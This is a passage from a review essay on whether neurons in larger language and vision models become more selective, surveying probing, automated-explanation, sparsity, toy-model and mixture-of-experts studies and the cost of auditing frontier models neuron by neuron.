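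Heap and colleagues did find that the trained models' entries were more complex in later layers, where they responded to more varied tokens. Entries in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every layer. A comparison of feature counts across model sizes would at least need to exclude the simple entries that also appear in random networks. Korznikov and colleagues found a related problem when they held some of an autoencoder's components at or near random values. Its interpretability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder.

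### A measurement that could settle it

Inserting known tasks avoids many of these problems, because researchers know how many there are and how often each appears. They could extend the method of Huang and colleagues to thousands of small artificial rules with a wide range of frequencies, and train models of several sizes, increasing the amount of text in proportion to the number of parameters. For each size, they would find the lowest frequency at which models usually learn a rule well enough to apply it to new examples.

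If frequency falls as P^(−t), features would grow as P^(t/a) and outgrow neurons if a were below 1.5 × t. The calculation above assumes that t is 1, but the experiment would measure it. For example, if a model with 100 times as many parameters could learn rules that were 50 times rarer, t would be about 0.85, and features would outgrow neurons if a were below about 1.27.

The other half of the measurement is the value of a, which depends on natural text. Researchers could compile a long catalog of places, species, grammatical patterns and programming functions without consulting any model, then count how often each appears. To check that the artificial rules are a fair guide, they could test whether models learn the natural items at similar frequencies. They could also count how many of the learned items have their own neuron, which would show directly whether feature growth keeps neurons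 mixed. Compiling the catalog would be the hardest part, because a model may use many distinctions that nobody would think to list.

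## What other measurements across model sizes show

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, started with a list of more than 100 known features and looked for neurons that matched them in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On average, larger models concentrated each feature in fewer neurons, which seems to support efficient coding. In other studies, researchers sampled neurons at random, asked people or language models what neurons respond to, or counted how many were active. Some of these studies found no effect of size, or the opposite effect. Most of these results are compatible because they describe different neurons or different properties of neurons.

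### A neuron for each known feature

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French, from a network's activations. The probes here are linear and give each activation a weight. If a probe can use every neuron in a layer, its success reveals little about any one of them, so sparse probing limits it to at most k neurons. When k = 1 is enough, a single neuron tracks the feature closely.

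Trying every group of neurons is impractical, since the 2,048 neurons in one layer of the smallest Pythia model form about 300 trillion groups of five. To compare model sizes, Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe on many neurons, kept the ones with the largest weights, and retrained it, repeating this as the number of neurons kept, k, fell from 256 to 1. For each k, they recorded the best F1 score in any layer. Their ten collections of features included natural and programming languages, parts of speech, capitalization, compound words and facts about people.

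Features for programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons as the models grew. Features for parts of speech and compound words changed little, and for some of the simplest features, such as capitalization, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons. The researchers suggest that small models already represent the simple features well, while some other features get their own neuron only in larger models. A large model may also split a feature, for example by having separate neurons for capital letters in abbreviations, in Python constants and in online shouting. A probe for capital letters then needs several neurons, so the feature looks less concentrated even though each neuron has become more specific.

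The search favors large models because it picks the best neuron from about 12,000 in the smallest model and about 524,000 in the largest. Even if neurons' selectivity for a feature followed the same bell curve in both, the best neuron would be about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean in the smallest model and 4.7 in the largest. The method also can't measure what share of neurons are selective. If 100 features each had a dedicated neuron in the largest model, those neurons would be only 0.02% of the total.

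A high F1 score doesn't prove that a neuron is monosemantic, either. One neuron scored above 0.95 at detecting the titles of research papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest came from section headings, which are so rare in random text that they hardly affected the score. Many neurons in early layers could distinguish a compound such as "social security" from its separate words, but also fired on a wide variety of unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons identified "social security" almost perfectly, because other phrases rarely activated all three. This is good evidence of superposition in a real language model.

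### Random samples of neurons

Gurnee and colleagues also switched off a single neuron that responds to French, which raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and 0.2% in the largest. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) ran a similar experiment at three sizes and interpreted the result as a hint that neurons become less monosemantic with scale. But the neurons it tested still mattered mainly for French at every size. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiment, the effect shrank 40-fold while the number of neurons grew 43-fold, so each neuron may simply have contributed a smaller share to the model's predictions.

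Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, tested the idea more directly, on 1,000 randomly chosen neurons from each of six Pythia models. They scored each activation z as (z − z̄)²/S², where z̄ and S² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activations. For each neuron, they found the labeled feature whose inputs had the highest average score, then compared the scores on those inputs with the scores on all inputs. They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

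The statistic fell as the models grew, whether the labels were natural languages, programming languages or sources of text. Because the neurons were sampled at random, this result describes the typical neuron and avoids the selection effect that complicates the Rosetta comparison. It agrees with what Dravid and colleagues found for the unmatched neurons in Pythia.

However, broad labels can make a specialized neuron look unselective. Suppose a collection of texts is divided equally among nine languages, and an on-off neuron fires on every French text and nothing else. Its statistic is 0.89. A neuron that fires only on French texts about fishing, a tenth of the French texts, is just as selective, but its statistic is 0.09. The decline Wang and colleagues found could therefore mean that neurons became more mixed, as the polarization view predicts, or that their concepts became narrower, as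 Cammarata's view predicts.

### Explanations written by a language model

Labels limit a study to features someone thought of in advance. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, avoided this by having GPT-4 write the descriptions. GPT-4 read text marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. It then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

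"Language models can explain neurons in language models" (2023) used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then scored each explanation on how well it predicted the neuron's activations. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. In its summary of the work, OpenAI reported that the technique does worse on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

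A low score can mean that a neuron is mixed, that its concept is hard to put into a few words, or that GPT-4 missed the concept. More capable models wrote better explanations, and people still did better than GPT-4, so the drop in scores for larger models may come partly from the explainer's limits. In 2026, Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to get accurate descriptions of neurons in a much larger model, which also suggests this.

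High scores were unreliable too. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons fired on only 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered only half of what the neurons fired on. An explanation's F1 score, which combines these two measures, was almost unrelated to its original score (correlation −0.1).

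The original test missed these errors because it used only ten pieces of text per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if "2001" appears in one of the five random pieces. If one piece in a thousand contains "2001", the test has about a 0.5% chance of catching the mistake.

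Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons caused the behavior that their explanations implied. For example, they gave the model the phrase "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activation of a supposed year neuron with its value from a different input. If the neuron represented the year, the model's answer should have changed to match the other input. They found no evidence that the neurons caused the behavior. They examined only GPT-2 XL, so their results don't show whether the errors get worse with size. Still, the results make the original scores weak evidence that neurons in larger models are more mixed.

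### Human tests on vision models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people could predict which images activate a unit. The researchers drew about 84 units at random from each of nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. They gave more than 130,000 responses in total.

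Participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the smallest and oldest. Training on 400 million images instead of 1 million didn't clearly make models easier to interpret.

The new images in this test were the ones with the most extreme activations. When the researchers made the task slightly harder for two of the models, by using images from the 99th percentile of activations, scores fell sharply. So even when people seemed to understand a unit, they could predict its response mainly for the images that activated it most strongly.

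This is only a weak test of the effect of size. The largest model is only 13 times the size of the smallest, the models have different architectures, and many of the units aren't neurons in MLP layers. The largest model is also about as big as the smallest vision models that Dravid and colleagues studied, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Even if they had covered the same range of sizes, a random sample of units could show no average change if a minority became more selective and the majority became less so.

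*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) later introduced an automated score that correlates well with the human results, which makes it practical to test far more units.

The 2023 study also found no meaningful relationship between how many images a unit is active on and how easy the unit is to understand. This matters because researchers often treat activation sparsity as a sign of specialization, and most of the evidence about model size concerns how many neurons are active.

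### Activation sparsity in ReLU models

In a ReLU network, a neuron counts as active if its activation is above zero. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) found that about half of the neurons in a T5 language model were active on each token before training, but only about 3% were active in the standard T5-Base model after training. Larger models were sparser. When depth and width were varied separately, the share of active neurons was smaller both in deeper models and in models with wider MLP layers, although the number of active neurons rose with width.

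Sparse activation doesn't require meaningful features. When Li and colleagues trained an image model on completely random labels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in every layer were active.

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied OPT models ranging from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models also use ReLUs. The larger models had more dead neurons, meaning neurons that never fired on a varied collection of over 20 million tokens. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% were dead. The other neurons also fired less often in larger models. A dead neuron makes a layer sparser, but it isn't selective for anything the researchers can observe.

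The same study also measured selectivity by counting neurons that detect particular tokens. A neuron counted as a detector if it fired at least 95% of the time when any token from a group of up to five appeared, and if that group accounted for at least 95% of its activations. Most groups contained variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Larger models had more detectors, and the largest had 5,351, only about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million neurons.

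The detectors and the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues suggest that the features there are mostly words and short phrases, a limited set, so a larger model can give more of them their own neurons. Later layers represent finer distinctions in meaning, which are too numerous for this. If that is right, the efficient-coding condition that neurons multiply faster than features may hold in early layers but not in later ones. Gurnee and colleagues did find mixed phrase neurons in the early layers of Pythia, but an early layer could easily have both these and token detectors, because a vocabulary has only tens of thousands of tokens and there are far more possible phrases.

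*Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that size hardly matters. They trained models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters and estimated the share of active neurons that each would approach with unlimited training data. Across this range, the share in ReLU models rose by 1.7 percentage points. For a later model with 2.4 billion parameters, the estimated share was about 6.5%, close to the others.

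Differences in shape may explain part of the conflict with the T5 results. Luo and colleagues kept the ratio of width to depth similar across sizes. In a separate test on their smallest ReLU models, relatively deeper networks were sparser, up to a point. Standard T5 models get deeper faster than they get wider. T5-Large has twice as many encoder layers as T5-Base (24 versus 12) but only a third more dimensions (1,024 versus 768). When Li and colleagues varied width alone, they widened only the MLP layers. This added neurons without adding room in the residual stream for more features, which is close to the case where efficient coding predicts sparser activity.

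*BitSparse* (2026) reported that about 18% of neurons were active in a model with 162 million parameters and 7% in one with 8 billion. Both models use a squared ReLU, but the larger one also includes a different type of layer, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

### Activation sparsity in models with smooth activation functions

Most current language models use smooth activation functions such as SiLU. Their MLP layers are usually gated, so each neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which is first passed through the smooth function. These activations are rarely exactly zero, so these studies need a rule for deciding which ones to ignore.

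Luo and colleagues tested both SiLU and ReLU models by skipping the neurons that contributed least to each layer's output until the model's perplexity rose by 1%. The estimated limit fell by 2.7 points in SiLU models between 100 million and 1.2 billion parameters but rose in ReLU models, though both changes are small.

The amount of training can distort comparisons across model sizes. With more data, the ReLU models became sparser and the SiLU models became denser, and larger models approached their limiting sparsity more slowly. If a small and a large model have the same limit and train on the same number of tokens, the larger one can look denser if both use ReLU and sparser if both use SiLU.

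Luo and colleagues also found that the distribution of how often neurons fire was similar at every model size, and that a given token activated about the same share of neurons. They then assumed that neurons specialize in a similar way at every size, which these measurements don't establish because neurons can fire equally often while responding to very different things.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, tested larger smooth models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They kept just enough of the strongest activations to make up a chosen fraction of the total, and set the rest to zero. For example, if the activations are 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the fraction is 0.9, the first three stay and the other two, 40% of the neurons, are turned off. For each model, they found the highest sparsity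 that preserved at least 99% of its original accuracy.

Larger models usually tolerated more sparsity, but there were exceptions, which may reflect uneven changes in width and depth, especially in Qwen2.5. The results also varied a lot between tasks. A larger model can activate a smaller share of its neurons and still have many more active neurons, as the Gemma 3 measurements by inneratom-ai showed.

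Szatkowski and colleagues also computed the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of directions that the activations make substantial use of. In Gemma and Llama, larger models had a lower effective rank as a fraction of the available dimensions. A wider layer may therefore give feature directions less extra room to avoid overlapping than its width m suggests. But effective rank depends mostly on the strongest directions, so it could miss many rare features, and the researchers measured it on only one set of test questions.

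### Comparing the results

The table leaves out overlap because none of these studies measured it directly.

| Study | What it measured | Parameters | Change with size | Which of the four quantities it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Neurons needed to detect a known feature | 70 million to 6.9 billion | Fewer on average, but varies by feature | Number of selective neurons, and how selective the best ones are |
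| Voita and colleagues | Neurons that detect particular tokens | 125 million to 66 billion | More of them | Number of selective neurons |
| Bills and colleagues | Scores of short explanations | Several sizes | Lower | Selectivity of the typical neuron, but weakly |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | How well people predict a unit's response | 6.8 million to 89 million | No gain | Selectivity of the typical unit |
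| Wang and colleagues | How strongly random neurons favor one label | 70 million to 6.9 billion | Weaker | Selectivity of the typical neuron |
| Dravid and colleagues | Rosetta neurons in language models | About 100 million to 30 billion | More numerous and selective, but a smaller share | Number, share and selectivity |
| Li and colleagues | Share of neurons active (ReLU) | Several sizes of T5 and image models | Lower | None directly |
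| Luo and colleagues | Share of neurons active (ReLU) | 100 million to 1.2 billion | Up 1.7 points | None directly |
| Luo and colleagues | Share of neurons active (SiLU) | 100 million to 1.2 billion | Down 2.7 points | None directly |
| Szatkowski and colleagues | Sparsity a model tolerates (smooth) | 1 billion to 27 billion in Gemma 3 | Usually higher | None directly |

The rows for Gurnee and colleagues and Wang and colleagues seem to conflict, although both studied Pythia models over the same range of sizes. This may be because Gurnee and colleagues searched for the best neuron for each feature, while Wang and colleagues sampled neurons at random. Suppose every Pythia model had exactly 100 neurons dedicated to features on a fixed list. A random sample of 1,000 neurons would include about eight of them in the smallest model, but usually none in the largest. The largest model would need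 about 4,300 dedicated neurons to keep the same proportion.

The larger models may well have other selective neurons, for features that the two studies' labels didn't cover. Both studies used labels broad enough to apply to a model with 70 million parameters, so they could miss neurons for finer distinctions that only the larger models make.

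## Whether size itself or training and architecture causes selectivity

Most of these comparisons use models that differ in more than size. The largest open models usually come from newer families than the smallest, with different training text, activation functions and layer designs. Even within a family, a larger model is usually deeper as well as wider, and developers often train it with a lower learning rate (the setting that scales each update to the weights). Any of these differences could change how selective the neurons are.

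Matching models of different sizes on one factor can leave them unmatched on another. The Pythia models all trained on the same amount of text, which is roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter for the 70-million-parameter model but 43 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. Researchers can learn how much factors other than size matter by changing them while keeping size fixed.

### Mixed neurons by accident

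Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, describe how networks can mix features even when neurons outnumber features. The random weights at the start of training can assign two features to the same neuron, and training can then make the overlap permanent. Spare neurons may therefore not be enough to make a network selective, since mixing can also have causes other than a shortage of neurons.

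They used a variant of the toy model of superposition, with n features, at least as many neurons (m), and exactly one feature present in each input. The loss also penalizes the sum of the absolute activations. For a given feature, the reconstruction error makes each weight grow in proportion to its current size, while the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. Suppose in one step the error adds 10% to each weight and the penalty subtracts 0.0025. A weight of 0.03 grows to 0.0305, but a weight of 0.02 shrinks to 0.0195. The cutoff between growing and shrinking rises during training until only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

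Two features may have their largest starting weights on the same neuron. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, so training does not push the features apart.

With n features and m neurons, any two features fall on the same neuron with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is n(n − 1)/(2m). About half have opposite signs, which leaves roughly n²/(4m) neurons with two features each. The table applies this to 256 features.

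| Neurons | Expected collisions | Neurons left with two features | Their share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 16,384 | 2 | 1 | 0.006% |

In trained networks with 256 to 4,096 neurons, the number of mixed neurons was close to the number given by the formula. Adding neurons makes mixing rarer, but much more slowly than it would if a shortage of neurons were the only cause. With one neuron per feature, a quarter of the neurons are still mixed, and getting down to a single mixed neuron takes about n²/4 neurons for n features.

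The share of mixed neurons is (n/m)²/4, where n is the number of features and m is the number of neurons, so it stays constant if both grow by the same factor. If a network gains 100 times as many neurons and 40 times as many features, it has 16 times as many mixed neurons, but their share falls by 84%. The number of mixed neurons can therefore rise while their share falls, even when all the mixing is accidental.

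It isn't clear how much of this mixing happens in language models. A reader of the essay predicted in a comment that it would largely disappear if features often appeared together, because sharing a neuron would then cause errors. The essay's lead researcher replied that most unrelated features seldom appear together, but agreed that this needs testing. Developers also rarely penalize activations, but a later paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, reports that noise can cause accidental mixing too. Efficient coding relies on penalties or noise to make neurons selective. These push each feature onto a single neuron, but they can also push two features onto the same one.

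Cammarata's audit of poles would not detect this mixing because the two features are on opposite sides of the neuron. Features could also mix accidentally in other ways, for example when they never occur in the same context.

### The same loss with different neurons

Jermyn and colleagues trained toy networks of 1,024 neurons that reached the same loss with different numbers of monosemantic neurons. Networks trained at higher learning rates had more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. At the lowest rates, many more neurons were polysemantic.

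The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive when unrelated features give it a small input. To encourage such neurons, the researchers lowered every starting bias by 1, so that no neuron was active at first, then used weight decay to move the biases slowly back toward zero. A neuron began to learn once its bias was high enough for some inputs to activate it. The researchers turned the decay off for the second half of training, so the final network still minimized the ordinary loss. This method produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried. Penalizing activity worked about as well, but it changes the training objective, whereas this method mainly changes where training starts.

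Even these networks kept a small group of highly polysemantic neurons, about one per input dimension. There were 33 with a 32-dimensional input, 65 with 64 dimensions and 130 with 128. These neurons mostly adjusted how confident the network was in its output. The method also depended on features being rare. When about 128 features were present at once in a 64-dimensional input, almost no neurons were monosemantic.

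Nobody has shown that the learning rate has the same effect in language models, but if it does, comparisons across sizes could be misleading. Larger models often train at lower rates, which would make their neurons less selective and could hide a benefit of having more neurons. In a harder toy task, where the network had to compute absolute values, more monosemantic networks also had lower losses, and the negative biases weren't enough by themselves.

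### Changing the activation function

Real language models provide better evidence that architecture matters. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced the usual activation function, which acts on each neuron separately, with one in which a strong input to one neuron weakens the output of the others in its layer. A softmax linear unit multiplies each neuron's input xᵢ by exp(xᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(xⱼ). Inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). So a feature concentrated in one neuron keeps almost all of its strength, while one spread over four neurons loses most of it.

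The team trained standard and modified models at five sizes, from 1 layer to 64 layers (50 billion parameters). Team members then inspected 60 randomly chosen neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In the models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of the standard neurons were interpretable, compared with about 60% of the modified ones. In the 64-layer models, it was 33% compared with 42%. With 60 neurons per model, the 64-layer gap is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

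The share of legible neurons in the standard models was about the same at every size, so changing the activation function made a bigger difference than making the smallest model thousands of times larger. The researchers also noticed neurons in small models that seemed to split in larger ones. For example, a neuron for hexadecimal text (numbers written in base 16) was replaced by neurons for particular hexadecimal characters. Cammarata's view predicts a steady share of legible neurons with increasingly narrow concepts, though 35% is far below Cammarata's estimate. The samples are too small to rule out the decline that the polarization view predicts, because a fall from 35% to 20% would be slightly less than two standard errors.

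The gain may also have had a drawback. With the new activation function alone, models performed only as well as standard models 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered this loss by adding layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard spread. But the rescaling can restore features that the softmax has suppressed. For one neuron that responds to "left" and "right", a researcher sorted about a thousand examples from before and after normalization. Unrelated examples were much more common afterward, especially among weak activations.

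Elhage and colleagues suspect that in the modified models, some features have their own neurons and others are hidden in weak activity. They later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can look monosemantic when it is strongly active and still be polysemantic overall. The experiment is good evidence that architecture changes how neurons appear when they are most active, but it doesn't show that the modified models had less superposition.

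### Removing most of the connections

Another way to discourage mixing is to limit how many connections each neuron has. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, so training determined which connections survived. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Jermyn and colleagues had earlier tried fixed, random sparse connections, which raised the loss substantially.

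The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the model fixed at its average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) with a similar loss. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then copies the type to the end of the string. Some parts of the circuit had a single meaning throughout the training text, but others didn't.

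For a model of fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model improved this trade-off, so a wider model could have smaller circuits at the same loss. When the researchers widened a model without adding nonzero weights, both its predictions and its circuits improved.

This is one of the clearest benefits of size in these experiments, but the number of connections per neuron also changed. Doubling the width while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed halves the average number of connections per neuron, whereas widening the layers of an ordinary dense model increases it. The benefit may therefore come from having fewer connections per neuron, in which case it wouldn't carry over to ordinary models.

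Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, longer training could add monosemantic neurons. Circuit size and selectivity are different measures, so these results don't conflict. Both results are reasons to control for training length.

The method doesn't yet work for large models. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which isn't the case in dense models.

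### Dividing neurons among experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the total number of neurons can grow while the number that process each token stays the same. Researchers can therefore ask whether neurons become more selective because there are more of them or because each one handles fewer inputs.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, built a mixture-of-experts version of the toy model. They compared a dense layer with 20 dimensions to layers that split the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The task was to reconstruct 100 features. The dense layer represented the most features per dimension, and layers with more experts represented fewer. Features in different experts don't interfere with each other directly, so each feature has fewer others to overlap with.

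The dense layer also had the lowest loss, though the gap shrank with more experts. The mixture-of-experts layers avoided some superposition by representing fewer features, rather than representing the same features with less overlap. Chaudhari and colleagues call these layers more monosemantic, meaning that their feature directions overlap less, but they didn't test whether the features line up with single neurons.

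*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) examined individual neurons in 12 real language models. It used sparse probes for 58 concepts, including parts of speech and types of code, and recorded the best score in any layer or expert. When probes could use only one neuron, mixture-of-experts models consistently scored higher than dense ones. Models that sent each token to a smaller share of their experts tended to have the highest scores.

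OLMoE-1B-7B and the dense OLMo-7B both have about 7 billion parameters, but OLMoE routes each token through only about 1 billion of them. OLMoE's best single neurons matched the concepts better than OLMo's, so total size can't explain the difference. Routing may not be the only cause, though, because the two models were also trained differently.

The probing method also favors mixture-of-experts models. The researchers tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it, and inneratom-ai found that this sorting can itself make neurons look more selective. The researchers started with 5,000 tokens per concept and kept a quarter for testing, so an expert that receives 6% of tokens has only about 75 test tokens, while one that receives 25% has about 310. Sparser models also usually have more experts to choose from, and the best score among many small tests is likely to be high partly by luck.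 This could account for some of the apparent benefit of sparser routing.

Researchers also disagree about how experts specialize. Herbst and colleagues describe them as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for formatting documents. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that a typical expert specializes in several unrelated domains at once. If so, a neuron could respond to one thing in each domain, and testing one concept at a time could miss this.

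### An experiment that would isolate size

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would train dense models on the same text, with the same vocabulary, activation function, normalization and training algorithm. Because "size" can mean different things, they would need several series of models. The first would add neurons to each MLP layer while keeping the residual stream the same. Others would widen the whole model or add layers. If selectivity rose only in the first series, the extra MLP neurons would be a better explanation than an increase in total parameters.

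The researchers would save each model at many points in training and compare models at equal numbers of tokens, equal tokens per parameter and equal loss, because no single amount of training is fair to every size. If larger models had more selective neurons in only one of these comparisons, training would be at least part of the explanation. The researchers would also try several learning rates at each size, since one rate could suit some widths better than others. They would repeat each run from different random initial weights to measure how much selectivity varies by chance.

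A fair comparison would test the same number of randomly chosen neurons at every model size and include both weak and strong activations. It would separately measure the share of neurons that are selective, how selective those neurons are, and how much feature directions overlap. Adding artificial features of known frequency to the text would help show whether neurons mix features because there are too few neurons. If many of these features still shared neurons after the MLP layers were widened to provide more than enough, accidental mixing would be a likely cause.

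Existing studies each cover part of this design.

| Study | What it held fixed | What changed besides the number of neurons | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dravid and colleagues, Pythia models with different seeds | Text and number of tokens | Width, depth and tokens per parameter | Counts matching neurons |
| Elhage and colleagues, standard models | Activation function and general design | Width and depth | Only 60 neurons per model, judged by strong activations |
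| Jermyn and colleagues | Features and input | Almost nothing | Toy networks |
| Gao and colleagues | Number of layers and of nonzero weights | Connections per neuron | Measures circuit size |
| Luo and colleagues | Ratio of width to depth | Width and depth | Measures activation sparsity |
| Cammarata, InceptionV1 | Training images and improved design | Not reported in detail | Scores near 100% leave no room to rise |

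The toy experiments best isolate the effect of the number of neurons, and in them the share of monosemantic neurons peaked at one neuron per feature. Among language models, the Pythia family is the best starting point. A useful first step would be to retrain one small Pythia model at several learning rates and measure its neurons the same way as the larger models' neurons. If the learning rate alone changed selectivity as much as a hundredfold increase in size seems to, the existing comparisons would need to be redone.

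## Whether selective neurons make frontier models easier to interpret

Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their day, want to use interpretability to find out whether a model represents a specific thing that worries them, and to be confident that they haven't missed anything important in the model. Increasing a model's size may make the first goal easier and the second harder, because larger models can have both more selective neurons and more neurons that nobody can explain.

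*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. Selective neurons help mainly with the first two steps.

### What gets easier

A selective neuron is a usable part that comes with the model, so researchers don't have to train an autoencoder to find it.

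Rosetta neurons also mattered more than other neurons in the one small model where Dravid and colleagues switched them off. Because they recur across models, researchers can find them without deciding in advance which concepts to look for. Recurrence might also save work. If a neuron in a new model matches one already described, the existing description is a good first guess, and AI agents can write descriptions for many of the others.

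Two results from Shone and Dunlap make it easier to follow how neurons work together. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. If the meaning changed at every layer, a neuron in layer 10 of a 64-layer model might need 54 descriptions, one for each later layer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still work out how the model recalls it.

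The allocation model of Dravid and colleagues gives a reason to expect that a given concept will be easier to find in a larger model. In the earlier example, the feature ranked 300th in importance has an isolation score of 0 in the network with 10,000 neurons and about 10 in the network with a million, so the larger network is the better place to look for it.

### How much is left over

Suppose the number of selective neurons grows as the total number of neurons to the power 0.6, the middle of the measured range for Rosetta neurons. A network with ten times as many neurons would then have about four times as many selective ones (10^0.6 ≈ 4). The table starts from a hypothetical network in which a tenth of the neurons are selective.

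| All neurons | Selective neurons | Their share | Other neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 40,000 | 4% | 960,000 |
| 10,000,000 | about 160,000 | 1.6% | 9,840,000 |

At each step, researchers gain more selective neurons than they had before, while the number of other neurons grows slightly more than tenfold. Some of those other neurons may still be interpretable.

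Cammarata reports a much smaller share of neuron poles not yet understood, 2% to 4% in Qwen3-32B. Alibaba's published configuration lists 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons each. That makes 1,638,400 neurons and 3,276,800 poles, so about 66,000 to 131,000 poles are unexplained. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need about 5 to 11 years of full-time work. If the percentage stayed the same, a model with ten times as many neurons would have ten times as many unexplained poles.

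Both views therefore imply that the unexplained part of a model grows at least in proportion to its size, but they disagree about how large that part is. If only 4% of Qwen3-32B's neurons were selective, almost 1.6 million would not be. Which view is right affects how hard a model is to understand more than a tenfold increase in its size would.

In the allocation model, the least isolated features are those that do least to lower the loss, and they may include some that matter to an auditor. Steps for growing a pathogen, or signs that a developer is running a test, are rare in ordinary text, so they contribute little to the average loss, and a network may spread them over many neurons. An audit that covers only the clean neurons could therefore miss them, although later training could isolate these features better, for example by teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests.

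### The cost of testing every neuron

*Neuron Persona Library*, a website, tested every neuron in Qwen3-8B, which took 884,736 runs even though the model is smaller than frontier models. Each of the 442,368 neurons had two runs, one that added a large multiple of the neuron's output vector to the residual stream and one that subtracted it. In each run, the model was asked "Who are you?" In about 4% of runs, it described itself as someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus.

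When a reply was incoherent, the researchers tried again with a weaker push, which brought the total to about 1.9 million replies. Each had at most 160 tokens, so they generated no more than about 300 million tokens in all, while models like this one train on trillions.

Such a test needs compute that grows more slowly with model size than training compute does. With a fixed number of prompts per neuron, testing compute is proportional to the number of neurons times the compute needed to run the model on one prompt. If width and depth grow together, the number of neurons grows as P^(2/3) and the compute per prompt grows as P, where P is the number of parameters, so testing compute grows as P^(5/3). Training compute grows as P² if developers increase the training text in proportion to P. A model with ten times as many parameters would then take 100 times as much compute to train but only about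 46 times as much to test.

Autoencoders appeared to need far more computation. TIME reported that researchers who had identified millions of features in Claude expected that finding all of them with existing techniques would take more computing power than training Claude did. If neurons turn out to be good enough units for explaining a model, listing and describing them probably won't be what stops researchers from understanding the largest models. But a single prompt reveals only a little about each neuron, which may act differently on other prompts.

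### Why the parts aren't enough

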